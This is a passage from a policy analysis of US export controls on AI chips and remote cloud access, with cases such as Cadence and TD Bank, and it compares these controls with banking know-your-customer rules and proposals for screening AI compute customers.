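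Finally, the seller asks the data centre to attest in writing that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site can run the servers, since a site with too little power suggests that the chips will end up elsewhere. The seller also looks more closely at sites of 10 megawatts or more, which could run about 1,000 of the servers in the earlier example. Even if such a site is genuine, it might be used to train models for Chinese companies.

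BIS adds that suppliers should, as a best practice, visit the data centre or use certified independent auditors to confirm what it has attested. This is the only measure in the guidance that involves inspecting the machines in person. A visitor can compare serial numbers with the order and check whether the racks are running, although a determined smuggler may prepare for a visit, as the replica servers alleged in the Super Micro indictment suggest.

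### Which steps the law requires

The wording of these documents ranges from prohibitions to suggestions, and the boundary moved in November 2026.

| What the seller does | Status |
|---|---|
| Gets a licence when the item, destination, end user or end use calls for one | Legal duty |
| Stops when it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to | Legal duty |
| Inquires into a red flag and resolves it before selling | A duty according to BIS's guidance, with legal force through the definition of knowledge |
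| Investigates ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau | Advice in May 2025; since 19 November 2026, a duty for chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories |
| Obtains end-user certifications and data-centre attestations | Advice in the May 2025 guidance ("should") |
| Visits the site or sends an auditor | Best practice in the May 2025 guidance |

The change in the fourth row came with the new control on remote access. Under that control, BIS now requires these companies to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct and indirect ownership. An exporter of advanced chips that waits for a red flag before asking about a customer's owners is therefore following an outdated standard.

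Even non-binding advice can have legal consequences. In the same May 2025 guidance, the agency tells exporters that a customer's unwillingness to attest to something may be a red flag. A seller doesn't break a rule merely by never asking for a certificate, but if it asks and the customer refuses, it must deal with the refusal. A seller that doesn't ask because it wants to avoid learning the answer is self-blinding.

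Most exporters must investigate only if they have a reason to be suspicious, but chip factories face a stricter rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that when a factory or packaging firm handles certain advanced chips for a designer without approved or authorised status, the rules presume that the chips are restricted data-centre chips. The factory has to overcome that presumption, and the November rule removed some of the ways of doing so.

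### What Cadence saw

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its customer was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is led by the Central Military Commission. The US government had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that it believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

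According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff on the day of the listing to warn them that sales to NUDT would need licences. Sales continued under another name, Central South CAD Center (CSCC). In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees of the Chinese subsidiary installed hardware on NUDT's campus, and NUDT staff downloaded software from Cadence's own portals. In 2019 an employee had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it with a mention of the People's Liberation Army removed.

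Cadence and its subsidiary exported tools to CSCC at least 59 times before ending the relationship in September 2020. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025) puts the gain from the offence at $45.3 million. Even then, Cadence let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip company that some Cadence employees considered effectively the same entity. Deliveries to Phytium continued until February 2021.

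The Chinese subsidiary's staff concealed much of this from the compliance department in California, and some earned commissions on the sales. Cadence nevertheless accepted responsibility for its employees' actions. The compliance department could have found the problem even if the sales team told it nothing. Some contracts named Phytium as the customer and gave NUDT as the place of work. Comparing installation addresses with the Entity List could have exposed CSCC, and sellers should look for such matches under the 2025 red flag on shared addresses.

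### The 130 servers in Taiwan

In a case from August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with unlawfully exporting 130 AI servers bound for China. *Your Export Control Check Probably Ends At Delivery* (Hennis, 2026), a consultancy's account of the case, reports that the accused include an employee of NVIDIA's Taiwan unit and two former employees of Super Micro's.

Prosecutors allege that false end-user documents listed a rented facility in Taiwan as the servers' location. Seventy-four of the 130 servers reached customers in China, some directly and others through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56 after noticing irregularities in the paperwork. NVIDIA said it would work with the authorities. Super Micro said that its cooperation had led to the arrests and that it was not a target of the investigation.

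These are allegations, and the prosecutors have not accused either company. If the allegations are true, the case shows that an end-user certificate offers little protection when the people preparing it are part of the scheme. The best way to catch it was through checks that did not depend on those people, such as having someone from another department visit the rented building to see whether the servers had arrived. Hennis advises companies that buy AI hardware to keep tracking where it is after delivery, when most compliance files are already closed. Sellers could do the same, but the standard focuses mainly on checks before the sale.

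Cadence's compliance officer had named the forbidden customer, and staff went on selling to it under an alias for more than five years. NVIDIA and Super Micro, by contrast, may have been deceived by their own people. Under the American guidance, officials can still attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so such deception is not automatically a defence.

### Subsidiaries of listed firms

The Entity List names particular organisations, but a listed firm can set up or buy a company with a different name. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with what became known as the Affiliates Rule. According to its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule automatically extends the same restrictions to any entity at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities.

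If one listed firm owns 30 per cent of a Singapore company and another owns 25 per cent, the rule covers the Singapore company because their combined stake is 55 per cent. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed firm owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns half of a subsidiary, the rule covers the holding company and therefore the subsidiary, even though the listed firm's economic share in the subsidiary is only 30 per cent.

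An equally split joint venture would meet the Affiliates Rule's ownership threshold but not Anthropic's. In another respect, the Affiliates Rule is much narrower than Anthropic's, because it applies only if an owner is on particular US lists. The Pentagon's 1260H list is not one of them, so the inclusion of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent on that list would not trigger the rule.

The most demanding part for sellers was a new red flag, the 29th in the supplement. A seller that knew a foreign party had a listed owner would have had to find out the size of the owner's stake. If it couldn't, it would have had to get any licence that the owner's listing required, unless an exception applied, so the customer would not have benefited from hiding the size of the stake.

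The rule was in force for less than six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, majority ownership by a listed firm does not by itself make a subsidiary restricted, though it may still be a reason to ask who will really use the product.

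BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would save sellers 245 licence applications. That number is small because it leaves out the main burden, which is tracing the shareholders of every foreign customer to find the few whose ownership matters. Exporters of advanced chips must do much of this tracing anyway under the November 2026 rule, which requires them to check for Chinese ownership whether or not the owner is on a list.

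### How much inquiry is enough

The best argument for the export-control standard is that it removes sellers' incentive to stay ignorant. If the law punished only sellers who knew for certain that something was wrong, the safest seller would be the one that asked the fewest questions. The EAR treats a seller that avoids learning a fact much like one that knows it. The standard also lets sellers concentrate on customers who give them reasons to worry, so for most products an ordinary buyer with a plausible order does not have to hand over its shareholder register.

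The standard also requires an exporter to explain the red flag, drop the sale or let the government decide, whereas a bank or an AI company may note a suspicious fact, add the customer to a watch list and carry on selling. Letting the government decide is valuable because it may know things about a front company that no seller could discover. And since every exporter works under the same rule, a careful company is less likely to lose the customer to a careless rival than it would be under the AI companies' voluntary terms.

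The main complaint is that sellers have to guess how much inquiry officials will later consider enough. Hughes Hubbard, which advises companies on these rules, calls decisions about the scope of due diligence "inherently subjective". Officials judge the seller's choices after a diversion is discovered, when the signs look clearer than they did at the time. Sellers are also getting less help from the government. Powers (2026) argues in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, also from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen.

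One answer is that an exact checklist would be worse. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* argues that the "high probability" standard lets companies design and defend their own way of focusing limited resources on the greatest risks. No company can investigate every third party exhaustively, and the standard does not require it. Smugglers could also learn from a fixed list which documents to forge.

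This works well for deciding which customers to investigate. It is less helpful to a seller on a deadline who has three plausible documents from a suspicious customer and must decide whether to ask for more. Under the guidance, that seller should ask the agency, but that helps less if the agency is slow to answer or has stopped giving informal advice. A large chip company can afford to wait or lose the order. A small reseller may not be able to, and resellers are often the only companies in the chain that deal with the final customer.

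The Cadence and Taiwan cases do not show how officials would treat an honest company that asked reasonable questions, received convincing lies and shipped the chips. Cadence's staff knew who the customer was, and Taiwanese prosecutors allege that insiders helped with the fraud.

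## Export control over rented chips and hosted models

The duty to resolve red flags arises when a seller exports something, but a company that rents out computing power keeps the chips in its data centre. The customer sends data and receives results over the internet. For nearly 18 years US officials treated such rentals as outside export control, and the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 only partly changed their position.

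### Why renting was not an export

The old position dates from a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the EAR do not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software. Sending code abroad or offering it for download there counted as an export, but letting a foreigner use a program hosted on an American server did not, as long as the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

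Access to a hosted AI model fits the same description. The customer sends a prompt and receives text, images or code, but never the model itself.

The opinions mattered little to AI until October 2022, when Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. After that, Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them in third countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent, despite being on the Pentagon's 1260H list, had contracts to rent much of a stock of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved into cloud computing.

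Both customers were Chinese companies that rented the chips openly, as the rules allowed. A data centre operator in Jakarta or Osaka had no export-control reason to look into a tenant's owners, because knowing who they were would not have changed whether the rental was legal.

### Partial restrictions before November 2026

In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that a seller might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A seller therefore had to know something about how its customer's customers intended to use a model that had not yet been trained. The warning did not cover training a model for banks or hospitals, even a very capable one.

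In January, a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensed exports of certain advanced chips to China. One condition required the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Buyers in China that wanted a licence therefore had to screen their remote users, while a cloud provider in Malaysia with more powerful chips had no equivalent duty.

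Congress was meanwhile considering a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access itself. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced it in 2025. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes his complaint that China could "access our tech through the cloud" because the existing controls were physical. The House passed the bill in January 2026. The bill's knowledge test is stricter on sellers than the one in the EAR, since negligence would be enough. A cloud provider that honestly never thought to ask who owned a large customer might have no "knowledge" under the EAR, but could be liable under the bill if a reasonably careful provider would have asked. The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, when the research firm SemiAnalysis still listed it as pending legislation.

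BIS guidance in May 2026 dealt with the overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in D:5 countries. By BIS's later account, shipping advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent was in one of those countries already required a licence, wherever the company itself was. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group therefore needed a licence to buy the chips but could rent them from a nearby data centre without one.

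### The licence requirement

The November rule closes most of that gap. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. (The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

The rule's licence requirement still applies to the chips, although some summaries describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will review applications case by case.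 Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

The wording covers direct and indirect access, and computing supplied "to or for" such a company. If a Malaysian contractor rents the chips and trains a model on them for a firm in Shanghai, the rental can be covered even though the Shanghai firm never logs in.

The test is where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not how large a shareholding is or whether the company is on a US list. A subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm that is on no US list is covered, although even the suspended Affiliates Rule would not have applied to it. A Dutch company with no parent would probably not be covered, even if a Chinese investor held 30 per cent of it.

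Knowledge has its usual export-control meaning and is assessed at the time of the transaction. Suppose an American distributor sells 2,000 chips to a data centre in Norway whose only tenant is a Norwegian research institute. The distributor has no reason to expect a Chinese customer, so it needs no licence under this control. Six months later the institute leaves, and the operator offers 1,000 of the chips to a Singapore company whose parent is in Shenzhen. The distributor's sale was still lawful, but the operator now needs a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that the control covers a later change of use even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. If the distributor learns of the new tenant and then gets an order for another 2,000 chips, it can no longer claim it didn't know.

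This control still applies when the chips are inside a foreign-made server, because the EAR's *de minimis* provisions do not cover it. Those provisions can exempt a foreign product from the regulations if it contains only a small share of controlled American content.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because it does not see them as the same security threat. The exemption covers, for example, the recommender on a Chinese retailer's overseas shopping site. It also means cloud providers have to check whether a customer is really training a recommender, since the customer could falsely describe another training job as one.

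### How many chips make a significant volume

The rule sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

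1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

NVIDIA's newer B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 333 of them reach the threshold. INF Tech's reported 2,300 Blackwell chips would total at least 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and all 15,000 at Datasection would total about 45 times the threshold.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, chips with the same TPP score as the H100. The same number of chip-hours spread over 759 chips would take about five months. That would be a serious delay in a race between developers, but it would not stop a patient customer with a project of that size. The largest models, which companies train on tens of thousands of chips, would take far too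 long to train below the threshold.

The rule adds together computing at linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites with 300 H100s each have about 4.7 million TPP per site. If they are linked and all serve the same Chinese customer, the total is 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves D:5 customers from the rest. An operator might do this to keep better records or to keep each site under the limit.

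It is less clear whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to separate customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, using 6.3 million TPP each and 12.6 million together. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to computing provided to "companies" above an aggregate threshold, which suggests adding the two, while Wiley Rein's refers to "an entity", which suggests counting them separately. A cautious operator would add them. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

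### What a cloud provider has to ask

The November rule requires data centres, as well as the firms that sell them chips, to investigate their customers' ownership. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving companies in D:5 countries must also identify their end users.

A cloud provider abroad with enough advanced chips to reach the threshold therefore needs to find out:

- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
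- whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls any part of it, directly or through other companies
- whether the customer will use the computing itself, resell it or work for someone else, and who the final users are
- how much computing it will use across all linked sites, and how much other D:5 customers already use there
- what the computing is for, if the customer relies on the recommender exemption

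The first three questions come from the rule's tests and its due diligence duty. A provider needs the other two to tell whether it has crossed the threshold or can use the exemption. It also has to keep the answers current, because a Chinese company can buy a customer halfway through a contract, and a reseller's growth can take the provider over the threshold without the provider signing any new customers.

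Whether a licence is required depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and a provider cannot identify the ultimate parent without tracing the customer's shareholders.

Providers that already have Chinese tenants have a short deadline. Any data centre that was giving a covered company significant computing power before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions", so it could lose its supply of new chips. Sellers have a separate grace period for shipments already on their way, which must arrive by 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

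### What the rule leaves out

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The licence requirement does not apply because the chips are never exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The Remote Access Security Act might cover such arrangements because it would control access itself. A separate Commerce Department proposal from 2024 would require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but not to get permission to serve them.

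A customer can also stay under the limit by splitting its work among unconnected providers. If three of them each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese company, each supplies 7.9 million TPP and none needs a licence under that limit, though the customer has 23.7 million in total.

The rule also removes a control on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights. The withdrawal changed little in practice because the control had never operated. However, officials now have no rule on sending a finished model abroad that is equivalent to the one on renting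 the chips that train it.

Ordinary access to a hosted model remains outside the rule as well. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group may now be unable to rent 1,000 H100s without a licence, but it can still send prompts to an American model if the provider accepts it as a customer. OpenAI and Google accepted such customers, but Anthropic did not. A company that wants to write software or analyse documents may find the model's answers more useful than rented chips. A company that wants to build its own model can use distillation to replace some of the computing work otherwise needed, though it still needs chips for training.

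### The June order to Anthropic

The US government had already shown that it could restrict access to hosted models without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The order restricted access by nationality, and a provider that has not established its users' nationalities can reliably obey such an order only by shutting everyone out. Customers nobody suspected therefore lost access too.

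The president's executive order that month called for a voluntary framework for testing top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

The June order gives model providers less guidance on adequate due diligence than the November chip rule gives cloud providers. Under the chip rule, a cloud provider can count its chips and ask about parent companies. The order gave other model providers no threshold and no list of questions to ask. It did show them that officials may demand that they distinguish between customers in ways their records don't allow, and a careful provider might start collecting nationality or ownership data for that reason alone, despite the privacy risk.

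### The government's reasons and the industry's objections

BIS calls the November control a "logical extension" of its limits on selling chips. Those limits exist because of what Chinese companies could do with the chips, so letting the companies use the same chips over a network would defeat the purpose. The agency argues that computing power on this scale can train and run models that help design weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

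The government also had in mind Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that supplied Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. Investigators suspect it of diverting NVIDIA chips to China as well. According to ABC News's account of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict NVIDIA's exports to Megaspeed. If the suspicions are right, Megaspeed both rented out computing power and smuggled chips, and its lawful business could have helped explain why it needed so many chips.

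Industry had protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, although the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) began its comments by accepting that export controls are an important tool for national security. The complaints about the new rule concern its legal basis, design and cost. BIS made a series of assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". These assertions matter to operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, because officials may question conduct that the operators had good reason to think lawful.

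Nanos and colleagues relay reports that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have reportedly frozen loans for related projects, and data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. If those reports are right, the disruption is real, but the remote-access control probably caused only part of it. The same rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to those four countries, which gave sellers a reason to stop shipments even to data centres without Chinese tenants.

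SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training at home and run the finished models overseas. Its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026), written a week before the rule took effect, supported some restrictions but warned that badly designed ones damage American interests. One argument for allowing rentals is that an operator can monitor a rented chip, record its use and cut the customer off, which nobody outside China can do with a smuggled chip. If the rule pushes a customer from renting to smuggling, the United States will know less about that customer.

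That argument would be stronger if operators had been watching closely before, but nothing required them to. BIS has promised to judge applications individually, so it could partly address the argument by granting licences on condition that operators identify users and monitor their work. It is unclear how often it will do so. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres with existing Chinese customers must have a licence or end the service 29 days later, possibly before BIS has answered any comments.

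## The banking standard: identify owners, grade the risk, keep watching and report

Since November 2026, cloud providers with large stocks of advanced chips have had to trace who owns their customers. Banks have done this for years, but for them it is an early step in a routine that lasts as long as the customer keeps the account.

The routine comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the Group of Seven countries founded in 1989. Its 40 recommendations include one on customer due diligence (Recommendation 10), and they take legal effect when countries write them into their own laws. In the United States, many of the corresponding rules come from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.

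### Identifying the customer and its owners

Suppose a small company that exports used farm machinery applies for a bank account. The Financial Action Task Force's *Recommendation 10*, as reproduced by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, calls for the bank to check the company's identity against "reliable, independent source documents, data or information". An extract from a public registry would do, but a letter on the company's own letterhead would not. The bank also identifies the person opening the account and confirms that they may act for the company.

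The bank then looks for the beneficial owners. Countries may set an ownership threshold, usually 25 per cent. If the bank can't tell from shareholdings who is in charge, it looks for someone who controls the company by other means. If it finds nobody, it records a senior manager. The US rule, issued in 2016, requires banks to identify every individual who holds at least 25 per cent of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it.

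An owner can arrange to stay below the 25 per cent threshold. If a woman owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 40 per cent of the exporter, her indirect stake is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent, and the bank need not list her as an owner. Open Ownership, which campaigns for ownership transparency, warns in *FATF recommendation 24* that a 25 per cent threshold can leave many relevant owners undisclosed.

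An American bank must verify the identity of the people a customer names as its owners, but it may generally accept the customer's word that they are the owners unless it knows something that casts doubt on this. A bank can therefore check a named person's passport without learning that somebody else is the real owner. A field experiment also found many firms willing to set up a shell company without seeing proper identification.

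Banks had expected to check these answers against a government database (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). But in August 2026 FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report their owners to it, and announced that it would delete the data it already held on US persons. Foreign companies that have to report must still name their foreign owners.

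FinCEN has also relaxed how often banks must identify and verify a company's owners. Until February 2026 they had to do so each time the company opened another account. According to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), they must now do so when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026) reports that a proposal of 17 November would make this relief permanent. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask for more than the minimum information about owners, and specify what they must collect on each owner. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) links the changes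 partly to owners' immigration status.

Finally, the bank asks what the account is for. The exporter might say it expects about $200,000 a month from dealers in Kenya and Ghana, and the bank can compare later payments with that estimate.

If the bank cannot complete these steps, Recommendation 10 requires it to refuse the account or end the relationship, and to consider reporting the customer to the authorities. A customer's refusal to say who owns it is enough to trigger this requirement, even without evidence of a crime. Banks may open an account before finishing verification if waiting would interrupt normal business, as with customers who apply remotely, but they should limit what the customer can do until verification is complete.

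### Grading the risk

Banks take these steps with every customer, but how closely they look depends on the risk. The examples of higher risk that CFATF reproduces include customers from abroad, companies with nominee shareholders (people who hold shares for someone else), businesses that take a lot of cash, ownership structures too complicated for the business, and payments from unknown third parties.

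Banks must make deeper checks, called enhanced due diligence, on higher-risk customers. A bank might ask about the source of the customer's money and the reasons for particular transactions, require a senior manager's approval and review the account more often. It might also insist that the first payment come from an account in the customer's own name at a bank with similar standards. An AI company could adopt this last measure immediately. ByteDance reportedly reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, and a payment from the employer's own bank account would have identified the employer. The measure would not help against a front company with its own account, or against staff who never admit that they are buying for work.

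The same list also suggests that a bank may sometimes make simpler checks on listed companies, which already disclose their owners, and on public administrations. This makes sense for preventing money laundering, but an AI seller that copied the list would give less scrutiny to a defence ministry, even though Microsoft's trouble with Unit 8200 concerned a ministry whose identity nobody doubted. AI companies can grade customers as banks do, but they need their own list of what makes a customer risky.

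### Watching the account and reporting

Four months later, the exporter receives $3 million from a company in Hong Kong that it has never mentioned to the bank. Banks use software to flag payments that don't fit a customer's profile. An analyst reviews the alert and may ask for invoices. If the exporter has sold a large fleet of tractors, the bank updates the file. If the explanation is unconvincing, or the bank suspects money laundering for any other reason, it sends a suspicious activity report to the country's financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports (FinCEN in the United States).

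The bank must not tip off the customer about the report, because a launderer who learns of an investigation can move the money and destroy records. If the bank reasonably believes its due diligence questions would alert the customer, it may stop asking them and file a report.

Under American export rules, a chip seller that sees a red flag must ask about it and may not avoid the answer. A bank may stop asking once it has reported its suspicion, because the government can then investigate. The report does not automatically close the account, and investigators sometimes prefer that the bank keep it open so that they can see where the money goes. A bank can therefore do everything the law requires while a launderer continues to use it. Export rules put more weight on stopping a bad sale, while banking rules put more on telling the government what customers are doing.

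### What TD Bank did not monitor

The standard also depends on banks carrying it out. In October 2024 TD Bank, the American retail bank of Canada's Toronto-Dominion group, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act. The Justice Department found that the bank had deliberately left categories of transaction out of its automated monitoring, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, which carries payroll and bill payments. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92 per cent of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

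Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them deposited large amounts of cash and gave staff more than $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing the transactions. Employees left the depositor's name off the reports the law required. In another scheme, five employees helped criminals open accounts and send money to Colombia.

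Prosecutors traced the failure to what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", a rule from senior executives that spending should not grow from year to year even though profits and risks did. The bank's penalties came to about $3 billion across several agencies, and it had to accept outside monitors and a limit on the size of its American business.

TD Bank had customer files, compliance staff and regular visits from government examiners, but its monitoring still missed nearly everything for six years. A rule requiring AI companies to monitor customers would therefore need to specify how much activity they must cover. Otherwise, a model provider could run excellent classifiers on its chat service and none on a bulk interface for large customers, and still truthfully say it monitors for abuse.

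Penalties change behaviour. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, according to Egan and Heim (2023). Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, draws on this history in a plan to extend the banking standard to AI.

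### Egan and Heim's plan for computing power

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, then at Harvard Kennedy School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that the US government require checks on customers who use enough computing power to train a leading model. They would set the threshold by the total number of calculations a customer buys. A cloud provider can work this out from its bills:

number of chips × seconds of use × calculations per second

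NVIDIA's H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> of the calculations used in AI training each second. A customer that rents 2,000 of them for 90 days therefore buys at most

2,000 × 7,776,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations

which is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Egan and Heim suggested as a starting point for the threshold. They put the cost of training it at about $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have qualified in 2023. Providers would warn themselves when a customer reached, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the limit, and would cut off any that crossed it without completing the checks.

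The calculations add up over time, so a customer could not avoid the threshold by training slowly, as it can under the November 2026 chip rule.

A customer above the threshold would provide much of what a bank requires, including proof of incorporation, its directors' names, and the nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner. It would also say what it wanted the computing for and name anyone it would sublet to. The provider would check these answers against government registries, keep records of whom it served or refused, and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose.

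Providers would report customers that matched the government's "high-risk" profile. Some of the suggested factors are simple, such as being on the Entity List. Others require judgement, including a board with significant ties to a country of concern, large data flows to or from such a country, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would receive the reports, run spot checks and order providers to pause or stop service. Egan and Heim also suggested rewards for whistleblowers and, eventually, an international body modelled on FATF.

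Their plan relied partly on the ownership database, which was due to open in January 2024. They expected it to make shell companies less useful, but still thought determined customers would try to hide. Now that American companies are exempt, the provider would have to rely more on the customer's own statements and on any spot checks by Commerce.

### The 2024 rule that never took effect

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader and shallower scheme. It would have required every American cloud provider to run a customer identification programme for foreign customers, however little they bought. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses, and identify any beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed programmes of their own, and providers would have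 had to stop dealing with resellers that didn't comply. Commerce could also have placed restrictions on serving particular customers or countries.

A separate part on AI would have required providers to report any transaction they knew of in which a foreign person could train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. A provider cannot easily tell this from a bill. It would have needed to know the purpose of the training as well as its size, and to guess what the trained model would be able to do.

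The identification requirement came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to fight cyberattacks, and the AI reporting requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting requirement. Commerce took comments until April 2024 but did not complete the rest of the rule. In December 2026 Microsoft was still asking for a requirement of this kind.

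### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft first called for know-your-customer rules in AI in 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, renewed the call on 8 December 2026. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Smith wants the government to require cloud providers to screen customers that develop AI on their systems and to report questionable behaviour.

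Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) extends the checks beyond computing power. Companies at several points in the supply chain would identify customers getting very large amounts of computing power or special access to risky capabilities, find out who is really behind them, and watch their later behaviour for signs of evasion or serious misuse. The last two tasks are similar to how banks identify owners and monitor accounts. Governments would agree on common triggers for enhanced due diligence and minimum standards for verifying owners, keeping records and sharing information.

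This covers a gap that Egan and Heim deliberately left by dealing only with training, since a model can become more capable afterwards. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how developers can improve results by giving a model more computing power while it answers, or by connecting it to tools. In one case they cite, a small model with openly available weights matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini once researchers let it combine many attempts at the same problem. A customer could do this with far less computing power than the training threshold.

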